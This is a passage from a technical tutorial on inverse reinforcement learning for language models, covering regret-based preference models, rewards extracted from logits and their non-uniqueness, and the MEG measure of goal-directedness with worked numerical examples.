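Raters may have advantages in mind too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question the assumption that people compare pieces of behaviour by total reward. They describe two clips of a speeding car, one in which it heads for a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but most people would surely prefer the second.

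Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*. When outcomes are certain, this is

regret = V\*(start) − [total reward + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a state under the best possible behaviour. The car about to crash has a terrible end state and therefore high regret. When outcomes depend on chance, their measure judges the decision and ignores the luck, so buying a lottery ticket remains a mistake even if it wins. Choices then follow a softmax over negative regret.

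They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, while the total-reward model can fail to. Consider an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Under the total-reward model, adding 2 to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But the agent now gains 1 per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

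They also asked people recruited online to compare clips from a simple delivery game with known rewards. The regret model predicted the choices better and led to better policies. This is good evidence for the model in tasks where people can tell what a clip will lead to. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder when they judge an essay on an unfamiliar subject.

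Models in which raters judge by regret and by total reward predict the same choices between complete answers to a single prompt. The dynamics are deterministic, and both answers start from the same state and end the conversation, so the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. The models differ when the conversation continues. Suppose a chatbot can guess what a user means, for a reward of 1, or ask a question that earns no reward itself but leads to an answer worth 2. Raters who judge by regret prefer the question 73% of the time. A developer who assumes that they judge by total reward infers that the question itself is worth 1 more than the guess. If the reward model applies that score to every later turn, training will encourage the chatbot to keep asking questions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of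 this kind of mistake.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds the regret model into training. For a soft-optimal policy, the advantage of an action is α log π(a|s), so the method replaces the advantages in the choice model with the policy's log-probabilities. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly, without a reward model, but it also covers decisions with many steps. If people choose by regret, it recovers the best policy from unlimited data. On simulated robot tasks, it matched earlier methods and trained 1.6 times as fast. These results show that the method is useful, but they can't establish how people judge.

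*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard way of training language models follows from either assumption. Two developers could therefore train identical chatbots and disagree about what the scores mean. One would take a high score to mean that the raters liked something for its own sake, while the other would think they liked what they expected it to lead to.

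### When one model's choices train the next

Developers also use language models as raters. If a trained model, acting as a rater, picks A over B with the same odds as when it answers, each round of training repeats both softmax steps. With a KL coefficient of α and a reference model that makes A and B equally likely in every round, the odds of A over B after n rounds are the first raters' odds raised to the power (1/α)^n. At α = 0.5, odds of 4 become 16 after the first round and 256 after the second, so the share of B falls from 20% to 5.9% and then to 0.4%.

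At α = 1 the odds stay at 4, but only if each round starts from the same neutral reference. If the latest model serves as both rater and reference, its odds enter the formula twice, so they grow from 4 to 16 and then 256 over the next two rounds. If humans rated every round and only the reference were updated, the odds would grow more slowly, from 4 to 16 and then 64.

An observer who thought a person had made the choices of the model with odds of 256, and who assumed β = 1, would infer a reward gap of 5.5, four times the original 1.39. If the observer knew that the model had gone through two rounds at α = 0.5, they could multiply the inferred gap by 0.5 twice to recover the raters' gap. They still could not tell whether the 20% of choices were mistakes or reflected the preferences of a minority.

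Real model raters may not behave like this. Rafailov and colleagues mention methods in which people write instructions for judging answers and a language model applies them. The model's judgments depend on those instructions and need not match how often it would give each answer itself. Repetition also works differently when the model is not retrained. Tan and Hong analyse a model that keeps revising its own answer. They prove, under assumptions that include a symmetry in the original model, that the distribution of answers moves towards a fixed one that favours better answers. This distribution does not sharpen without limit, because the model's probabilities never change.

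The formula predicts that the odds are squared, but direct evidence is lacking. The lopsided probabilities in Llama-2-7B describe only one reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning* cites a finding that words typical of ChatGPT have become orders of magnitude more frequent in academic papers, which suggests that a model's habits can enter the text that later models learn from. Testing the prediction would require data on how often several successive models choose each answer in the same pairs, as well as the KL coefficient and reference policy used for each model.

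## Reading a reward out of a language model

Before any rater compares answers, developers train a language model on ordinary text, adjusting the network to make each token as probable as possible given the tokens before it. This training uses no reward. Several research groups have nevertheless treated the resulting model as a soft-optimal agent and extracted a reward function from its probabilities. They can always find one, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. It is harder to tell whether that reward is a goal the model has or only a measure of how common a text is.

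### A text's log-probability as its total reward

As in chatbot training, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token, which leads to the longer text s′. With a temperature and a discount factor of 1, the soft Bellman equations give

**log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)**

Now add up this equation over all the tokens of a text. The intermediate soft values cancel, as they did along the taxi routes, and the last one is zero because no reward follows the end of the text. This leaves

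log π(text | prompt) = total reward − V(prompt)

A text's total reward is therefore its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the name of a city and a model can give three two-token answers. It starts with "New" 80% of the time and continues with "York" (75%) or "Delhi" (25%). Otherwise it starts with "Old" and always continues with "Delhi". It therefore answers "New York" 60% of the time, and "New Delhi" and "Old Delhi" 20% of the time each. Whatever the constant is, the total reward of "New York" exceeds that of either other answer by log 3, or about 1.10.

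The probabilities do not determine how the total is divided between the tokens. The table shows four ways to divide it for the answers that start with "New", with the prompt's soft value set to 0.

| Soft value after "New" | "New" | "York" | "Delhi" | Total for "New York" | Total for "New Delhi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.51 | −1.61 |
| −0.22 | 0 | −0.51 | −1.61 | −0.51 | −1.61 |
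| 5 | −5.22 | 4.71 | 3.61 | −0.51 | −1.61 |
| −5 | 4.78 | −5.29 | −6.39 | −0.51 | −1.61 |

All four rows produce the same policy, so an observer could infer a strong preference for the word "New", a strong aversion to it or indifference. The soft value after "New" is the free function f in Cao and colleagues' formula, applied to text.

### Endogenous reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose one of these divisions and call the result an *endogenous reward*. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat the logits as soft Q-values and derive the soft values from them. The reward for a token is then its logit minus V(s′), the soft value of the next state.

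Li and colleagues justify this with inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an IRL method that Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021. In its offline form, the observer has only a fixed record of behaviour and looks for the function Q that maximises the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over all recorded steps. Q(s,a) − V(s) equals log π(a|s), so next-token training maximises the same sum. The trained model's logits therefore also solve the observer's problem, and Li and colleagues conclude that the endogenous reward is equivalent to one learned by offline IRL. The proof is sound, but it uses no fact about language, so it would apply equally to a table of how often each word follows each piece of text.

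The logits correspond to one row of the table above, but the training text does not determine which row. Logits of 1.10 and 0 for "York" and "Delhi" give probabilities of 75% and 25%, and so do logits of 6.10 and 5. Adding 5 to both logits moves 5 units of reward from "New" to whichever token follows it. Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward even from perfect knowledge of the writers' policy. They therefore limit their first guarantee to comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, where the way reward is divided between tokens makes no difference.

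The guarantee assumes that the writers of the training text are soft-optimal for some unknown true reward. Let ε be the largest gap between the model's and the writers' log-probabilities for any token. For answers of H tokens, the preference probabilities under the endogenous reward and the true reward differ by at most αHε/2. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.5 for answers of 100 tokens. At 200 tokens it reaches 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

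A further theorem bounds how far a model can fall short of the writers in true reward, before and after reinforcement learning on the extracted reward. For a model that only imitates the writers, the bound grows with H²ε, because a small error leads to unfamiliar text in which the model makes more errors. After reinforcement learning, the bound grows with Hε. Li and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models.

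However, the "true reward" in these theorems may only measure how common a text is. The writers are soft-optimal for a reward equal to their own log-probabilities, so such a reward satisfies the theorems' assumption. Suppose the model of city names has copied its writers perfectly. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would make it answer "New York" every time, for a total reward of −0.51, whereas the writers average −0.95. By the theorem's measure, the model would then outperform the writers, although it would only have stopped giving less common answers such as "Delhi".

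With a KL penalty, one can put the endogenous reward into the formula for the best policy in chatbot training. If the original model π̂ is also the reference, the result is

π(text) ∝ π̂(text)^(1 + 1/α)

So the best policy is the original model with its probabilities for whole answers sharpened. At α = 1, the odds of "New York" against "New Delhi" rise from 3 to 9. At α = 0.01, the value Li and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds would be 3^101, though a training run might not reach them.

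They also argue that a second round would achieve nothing, because the trained policy is already optimal for its own reward. This is true once the model always gives the same answer. But with a KL penalty, a second round that took both the reward and the reference from the trained model would sharpen it again, raising odds of 9:1 to 81:1 at α = 1.

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs from which a reward model has to pick the better one. They took the logits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose the answer with the higher total. This was correct 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four separately trained reward models and 64.6% for the best of three methods that prompt the same language model for a verdict. The average was high because the method scored 84.7% on chat, where no trained reward model exceeded 71.2%. It scored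 only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, and on the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

This reward is useful because it matches trained reward models without further training. But developers had already tuned the language model to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflect that tuning as well as ordinary text. If the tuning used human preferences, the rankings may reflect them too.

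Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. Its average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 percentage points on the AIME 2024 competition to 10.7 on Minerva. In one example, the original model fails to solve a problem and starts producing nonsense and programming code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution.

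Sharpening could produce this kind of improvement, because it makes unlikely continuations even rarer. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, so their results do not show how much of the gain lowering the temperature further could have produced. They call the results initial and warn that a model may reward itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned. They suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

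### Penalising large rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected next-token training with IQ-Learn a year earlier. They rewrote the IQ-Learn objective as a quantity to minimise at each recorded step:

λ · [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]² − log π(a|s)

The second term is ordinary next-token training. The expression in square brackets is the extracted reward, so λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. At λ = 0, only next-token training remains. Li and colleagues later analysed this case, in which the objective does not depend on how the reward is divided between tokens.

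Wulfmeier and colleagues then checked whether the extracted rewards tracked the quality of a model's output. They fine-tuned models for summarising, translation and maths, added up the rewards for each text the models wrote, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and standard quality scores. Ordinary next-token training gave almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04). For an IQ-Learn version with the penalty, the correlations ranged from 0.17 for maths to 0.65 for one of the summarising scores.

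That version also trained on different data, which included some of the model's own output and so gave it poorer texts to contrast with the demonstrations. The penalty still seems to have contributed, since the correlation for translation rose with λ while the share of the model's own output stayed the same.

The near-zero correlations appear to conflict with the good rankings on RM-Bench, possibly because Wulfmeier and colleagues pooled texts from different prompts. Each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, which could hide a relationship among answers to the same prompt. RM-Bench compares only answers to the same prompt, so the constants cancel.

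### Comparing a model with its earlier self

In *Beyond Imitation*, a separate group, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), extracted rewards from models trained on demonstrations, which here are prompts with good answers. They prove the same equivalence between next-token training and IQ-Learn, assuming a discount factor of 1 and no penalty on the reward. They also prove that the error in the extracted reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, where μ measures the curvature of a penalty on the reward. This bound gives no assurance about an ordinarily trained model, because the equivalence assumes no penalty, and as the penalty vanishes, μ falls to zero and the bound grows without limit.

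The log-probability makes a poor reward for training because every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 add up to −10.2. The shorter text gets the higher total although each of its tokens is less probable. *Beyond Imitation* therefore subtracts the log-probability under an earlier version of the model, saved halfway through training on the demonstrations:

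reward = log π_final(a|s) − log π_halfway(a|s)

The group trained four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compared each resulting model with its version from before reinforcement learning on three sets of prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

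| Reward | Range of win rates |
|---|---|
| Final minus halfway log-probability | 55–67% |
| Version that keeps the soft values | 52–64% |
| Final log-probability alone | 40–51% |

With the final log-probability alone, the models got worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is fairly strong evidence against treating a model's raw log-probabilities as a measure of how good an answer is. Keeping the soft values should not change the best policy in theory, but it lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 percentage points. The group attributes this to noise in the soft values, which makes training less stable. The difference therefore isn't evidence that one way of dividing the reward is more correct than another.

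Like the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, this difference measures how much training raised a text's probability, not how common the text is. Reinforcement learning on this difference pushes the model further in the direction the demonstrations were already moving it.

The researchers chose the halfway point because it worked best. An earlier or later version would have given a different reward, and no property of the final model determines which of these is its reward.

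*Beyond Imitation* also illustrates the rewards for single tokens with a worked problem about overtime pay. When the researchers changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward and the scores of most other tokens hardly changed. This suggests that the method can locate a mistake. But this is one example, and the wrong digit is also an improbable token, so low probability alone might explain its low reward.

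### Scores for whole texts and for next tokens

An *autoregressive* model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends only on the text before it. An *energy-based* model gives every complete text a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert one into the other with the soft Bellman equation, which it derives from the chain rule of probability. The chain rule says that a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it.

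In the city example, the scores for the complete answers are −0.51 for "New York" and −1.61 for each of the others. Working backwards, we get a soft value of log(e^(−0.51) + e^(−1.61)) = −0.22 for the state after "New" and −1.61 for the state after "Old". Exponentiating these gives 80% and 20%, the right probabilities for the first token. "New" is four times as probable as "Old" because it can lead to two answers, one of them common.

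Converting rewards to logits is impractical for real models because it requires considering every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The reverse conversion, from logits to rewards, takes little computation because it needs only the logits along the text. Li and colleagues use this calculation.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the conversion is a *bijection*, meaning that each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of logits and vice versa. But different reward functions can produce the same probabilities. For example, the logits 1.10 and 0 give the same probabilities as the logits 6.10 and 5, although the two pairs correspond to different reward functions.

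Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and makes models fail at tasks that need a plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token predictor gives each token a score that includes the soft value of everything that could follow. If a trained model fails to plan, they argue, its training did not reach this optimum.

Their proof treats the logits as an unlimited table with a separate entry for every possible text, which a real network has to approximate. For texts of up to T tokens, they bound the KL divergence between the two kinds of model by 2T times the largest error in any logit. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, so the two distributions could still be very different. They also show that a network with arbitrarily small errors exists, but its internal layers have to grow with the vocabulary,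 and training may not find it. In their experiments, which used vocabularies and texts small enough for exact calculation, both kinds of model reached the same minimum.

The result therefore counters the claim that next-token training rules out looking ahead, but it does not show that any existing language model plans. Somebody could count 100 answers, find that 80 start with "New", and write down 80% without considering what follows. That number would still satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly, because the frequency of a first word includes all its continuations.

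### A claim of uniqueness

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, claim that the endogenous reward is unique after all. They note that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a function f of the state, as in the table of city names. But they argue that the softmax removes this freedom, because the network's probabilities must add up to one at every step. They conclude that the extracted reward is the only one of minimal norm, or overall size, that fits the data.

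The argument fails because normalisation hides f. Since the probabilities are made to add up to one, logits of 6.10 and 5 give the same behaviour as logits of 1.10 and 0. Chen and colleagues say that the logits determine the soft value "up to a constant", but that constant can differ from state to state, and f is such a set of constants.

An extra assumption, such as that the network's logits are its Q-values, can make the reward unique for that network. Under that assumption, another network with identical probabilities can still have a different reward.

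Another option is to choose the smallest reward, which requires a definition of size. With the prompt's soft value kept at 0, minimising the sum of the squared rewards for "New" and for the "York" and "Delhi" that can follow it gives −0.71, 0.20 and −0.90. Weighting each square by how often its token occurs, as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' penalty, gives −0.39, −0.12 and −1.22. Each definition gives a unique answer, but they disagree on whether the reward for "York" is positive or negative. The logits need not agree with either answer, because ordinary next-token training includes no penalty on size.

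Chen and colleagues' method does not depend on the claim. They correct the endogenous reward by adding a term that contains the same soft values with the opposite sign. The soft values cancel, leaving the token's log-probability and a term for how far the model has moved from a consensus of its successful answers. They also warn in the main text that the endogenous reward measures statistical likelihood, not sound deduction.

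To build that consensus, they sample 64 answers to each question and keep those that a checker accepts. With the language model Qwen2.5-72B, they report a success rate of 65.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 53.9% for the endogenous reward and 46.2% for the original model. The checker adds information about which answers are right, so the improvement does not show that the model's probabilities contained that information.

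### Models whose training reward is known

Researchers can test these methods on a model fine-tuned on a known reward. If the reference model is also available, the reward is in principle easy to recover, because at the training optimum α log(π/π_ref) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, as in direct preference optimisation.

An observer who doesn't know the reference model can get even the sign of a reward difference wrong, as he did when the commuter's habits favoured the bus. Suppose developers give a polite answer a reward 1 higher than a rude one, with α = 0.5, and the reference model favours the rude answer by odds of about 20 to 1, a log-odds of 3. The reward adds 2 to the log-odds of the polite answer, so the rude one is still ahead by 1, and the fine-tuned model gives it 73% of the time. An observer who sees only this model infers that the rude answer has the higher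 reward.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tries to reconstruct the training goals of language models with maximum-margin IRL. Like the maximum margin planning fitted to the taxi routes, it looks for a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than any alternative. It does not assume a softmax, so it avoids one possible error. But it would still infer the wrong training reward from the model with the rude answers, because that model's behaviour is a compromise between the training reward and the reference.

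*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to track how the probability distribution over rewards narrows as more data arrive, then fine-tunes a model on the inferred reward to check the result. The paper presents this as a way to verify "what goals an LLM is actually optimizing". Reporting the uncertainty is an improvement because it lets an auditor see where the data are consistent with several rewards.

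If the observer assigns rewards to single tokens, more text narrows his estimate of the totals, but his beliefs about how to divide them among the tokens come from his initial assumptions. Fine-tuning a model on the inferred reward can expose a wrong total, but it cannot distinguish between rewards with the same totals, because they all train the same policy.

A close match with a known training reward would therefore show that the method recovers what training added to the reference model, at least for prompts like those in the test. It would not show that the model pursues that reward in other situations.

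### A goal or a frequency

For a model trained only to predict text, the total extracted reward is the logarithm of how often the model expects the text to follow the prompt, plus a constant. Li and colleagues likewise observe that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward. Most long texts never occurred in the training data, so the reward reflects a predicted frequency rather than a count, which is how it can rank answers to new questions.

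Such a ranking can favour a common mistake. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question online repeat a misconception and 40% answer correctly. A model that matches these frequencies gives the misconception a reward 0.41 higher than the correct answer. If developers trained the model on its own reward with α = 0.1, the odds in favour of the misconception would rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹¹, or about 86, and the model would repeat it 99% of the time.

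The extracted reward still does better than chance on many benchmarks, probably because people who write answers usually try to be right. Their aims affect which texts are common, and therefore affect the model's probabilities. The reward then describes the writers as a group, just as one set of weights described all 25 taxi drivers, and it may not match any individual writer.

The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave one language model four sets of instructions, each describing the preferences of a different field, and tested the model under each set on answer pairs from all four fields. The model picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with the instructions for academic work and 30% of the time with those for entertainment. They present this as an advantage, since developers can adjust the reward without training a new one. But it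 makes the reward hard to interpret as a single goal of the model, unless that goal is to follow instructions, and one could not tell that from the logits alone.

The case for attributing a goal to a language model is stronger when developers have fine-tuned it on a reward, because the reward influenced its probabilities. But an observer who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether they came from a reward or from ordinary text. Suppose a reference model gives the three city names equal probability, and developers fine-tune it at α = 1 on a reward that is 1.10 higher for "New York". The fine-tuned model answers "New York" 60% of the time and each of the other names 20% of the time. A model trained only on text in which "New York" is three times as common as each of the others has the same probabilities, so the formula extracts the same total rewards from both models.

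## Measuring how far behaviour supports a goal

Most of the methods so far assume that the chooser is softly optimal for some reward, so they cannot show that it has no goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) test this assumption in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They choose a candidate goal, work out what a softly optimal agent with that goal would do, and measure how much better this predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

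### Dennett's criterion

The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In what he called the *intentional stance*, an observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Under the *physical stance*, the observer instead predicts from the laws of physics and the system's construction.

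*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three cases. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better explanation. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A Go program may only convert positions into moves through a huge list of numbers, but the assumption that it wants to win is short and predicts a lot.

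The criterion depends only on what a system does. An observer therefore has the same grounds for ascribing a goal to both language models that answer "New York" 60% of the time, although only one learned from a reward.

### The score of a mouse

Let U be a utility function, which is this literature's term for a reward function, and let π_β be the soft-optimal policy for U with rationality parameter β. If the agent has n actions at each step, its score is

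**MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n))]**

The average E is over the agent's actual behaviour, and the sum is over its decisions. MacDermott and colleagues derive this measure by taking the policy with the greatest causal entropy at each achievable level of expected utility, so that they do not assume the agent is competent. When the agent can observe the whole state, these policies are exactly the soft-optimal ones, with β ranging from minus infinity to infinity.

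In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves left or right. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the odds that a soft-optimal mouse goes to the cheese are e^(2β) to 1.

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Setting β to log 2, or 0.69, gives odds of 4 to 1, which match this rate exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0.69.

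MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by a geometric average of e^0.19, or about 1.2, so the odds are about 7 to 1 after ten moves. Each move by the mouse that always goes to the cheese doubles the odds, so they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten moves.

An observer who has only recorded runs can replace E with the average over those runs. This estimate is too high on average if the observer fits β to the same runs, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but after a single run, either β = ∞ or β = −∞ fits perfectly and the estimate is 0.69. With ten runs the estimate still averages 0.05, and the error approaches 0 as the number of runs grows.

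### Why β has to vary

A simpler method would be to put the utility into the softmax rule with β = 1 and see how well it predicts behaviour, but the result would depend on the utility's scale. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the model gives each move a probability of 88%, or a log probability of −0.13. If the observer doubles the utility, to +2 and −2, the probability rises to 98% and the log probability to −0.018. The mouse now looks more goal-directed, although its behaviour is the same and the new utility expresses the same preference.

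For the 80% mouse, doubling the utility has the opposite effect. The average log-probability drops from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing, because the model's predictions are now too confident. When β is free, its best value changes to cancel the change of scale, and the two mice keep their scores of 0.69 and 0.19. MEG does not need to separate β from the scale of the utility, because it measures only how well the best combination predicts behaviour.

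### Invariance, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. One is that multiplying the utility by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change the score.

The measure ranges from 0 to the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of moves available at each decision. It cannot fall below 0 because uniformly random choice, the soft-optimal policy with β = 0, is always among the candidates. It reaches the upper limit when there is only one optimal policy and the agent follows it. For example, an agent that has four possible moves and always makes the single best one scores log 4, or 1.39, per decision. If two moves are equally good and the agent picks between them at random, it scores only log 2, or 0.69, because two of the four moves serve the goal equally well.

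Predictable behaviour can still get a low score. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, just as a random mouse does, so the best-fitting β is 0 and the mouse's score for cheese is also 0.

Finally, an agent scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect. If the utility depends only on tomorrow's weather, every policy for the mouse has the same expected utility, and the one with the greatest entropy is to choose at random.

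Since the scale factor β can be negative, a policy that minimises a utility scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. They also offer a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random choice.

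The sign still depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but confuses left and right, so it always walks away from the cheese. The original measure gives this mouse 0.69, and the signed version gives it −0.69. Both scores correctly describe the effect of its moves, but an observer would be wrong to conclude from the negative sign that the mouse dislikes cheese.

*Math for AI safety* (Lionel Levine, 2026; not the Levine who wrote the tutorial on control as inference) describes a thermostat that has been rewired to an air conditioner. Whenever the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. Its unsigned score for keeping the room at the set temperature could be as high after the rewiring as before, because it now fails as reliably as it used to succeed. The signed score would turn negative, showing that the thermostat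 had not adapted.

An observer who already knows what an agent wants can sometimes use such changes to find out what it believes. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments while an experimenter varies the probability of a hidden condition that determines which one works. The experimenter can infer the agent's estimate of the treatments' effects from the probability at which it switches between them. But Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions.

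### When the goal is unknown

When an observer suspects that an agent is trying to influence something but doesn't know in which direction, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. One such class is every utility that depends on some chosen *target variables*. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utilities differ in substance: cheese is better, cheese is worse, or it makes no difference. The first two always give the same score, because one is the other with its sign reversed.

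The targets have to include any instructions the agent follows. Suppose passengers send a taxi to the airport or the station equally often, and it always obeys. If the target is the destination alone, the taxi scores 0, because it reaches each place half the time. If the target is the destination together with the request, it scores 0.69 per trip.

Another theorem concerns intermediate goals. If the commuter's choices affect her annual bonus only through whether she arrives on time, her score for punctuality is at least as high as her score for the bonus. This is because we can assign arriving on time and arriving late each a utility equal to the average value of the bonus that follows. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the predictions are the same. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal in its near-term effects, provided that the agent has no other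 way of influencing the outcome. But he may also mistake a means to her goal for something she wants in itself.

To compute the score for a known utility, MacDermott and colleagues start with some β, find the soft-optimal policy and adjust β in proportion to

(agent's expected utility) − (model's expected utility)

The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 1 the model's expected utility is 0.76, which is too high, so the search lowers β to 0.69, where the model's expected utility is also 0.6. Ziebart and colleagues matched averages in the same way for taxi routes, but here utility is the only feature. The search always finds the best β because the predictive score has a single peak.

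When the utility is unknown, a neural network represents U, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score. Whether or not the utility is known, the observer must be able to try other policies in the agent's environment, so records of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

### Experiments on a windy cliff

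MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and on 30% of moves, wind blows the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, the agent moved at random on a fraction ε of steps and followed the optimal policy on the rest. The table shows its score for the real reward and for the best utility the neural network found.

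| ε | Real reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores correctly fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random. But the score for the real reward is surprisingly low even at ε = 0.1. A fully optimal agent scored 37.8 for the same reward, so acting randomly on 10% of steps removed most of the evidence for the goal the agent was pursuing on the other 90%.

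The softmax rule probably causes this. It predicts that an agent will make mistakes that lose little utility far more often than mistakes that lose a lot, whereas this agent slips equally often everywhere, including next to the cliff. Suppose half of an agent's choices have a utility gap of 1 and the other half a gap of 10, and it picks the worse option 5% of the time in both. A high β makes mistakes on the large-gap choices almost impossible, so the best fit is a low β of about 0.42. The model then predicts that the agent will get the small-gap choices right only 60% of the time. The score is 0.32 per choice, but a utility that made all the gaps equal would score 0.49. A learned utility can raise its score in this way by fitting the pattern of the agent's mistakes. MEG therefore tests a goal and a theory of errors together, and a low score may mean that only the theory of errors is wrong.

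The other experiment used optimal agents and made the goal easier to reach by extending it over more squares.

| Goal squares | Real reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward fell by about half, though it rose slightly between three and four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The best utility found kept a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the real reward did.

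With three goal squares, the agent's real reward scored 16.8 and a narrower invented one scored 33.6. An observer who assumed that the highest-scoring utility was the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the agent did not want the other squares, when it had just never needed them. With one goal square, the best utility found scored lower than the real reward, which is possible only because the search for a utility can miss the maximum. All these tests used simulated agents in one small grid, so they show that the algorithms run and respond sensibly, but not that the scores would be informative for a complex system.

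### How the class of utilities affects the score

A rich enough class of utilities fits any policy. If the utility may depend on the agent's own actions, log π always fits perfectly, and the score for a single decision is log n minus the entropy of the policy. The loaded die that shows six half the time scores 0.29, and the language model that names three cities scores 0.15. These scores measure only how far the probabilities are from equal.

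MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid the trivial fit by choosing target variables, such as the squares an agent visits, that exclude the actions. They also mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative.

Choosing too few targets causes the opposite error. If the mouse is looking for water and the observer measures only cheese, the score may be close to 0. An agent can also look aimless on a yes/no variable and very purposeful on one with more categories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as evidence that the agent has no goal.

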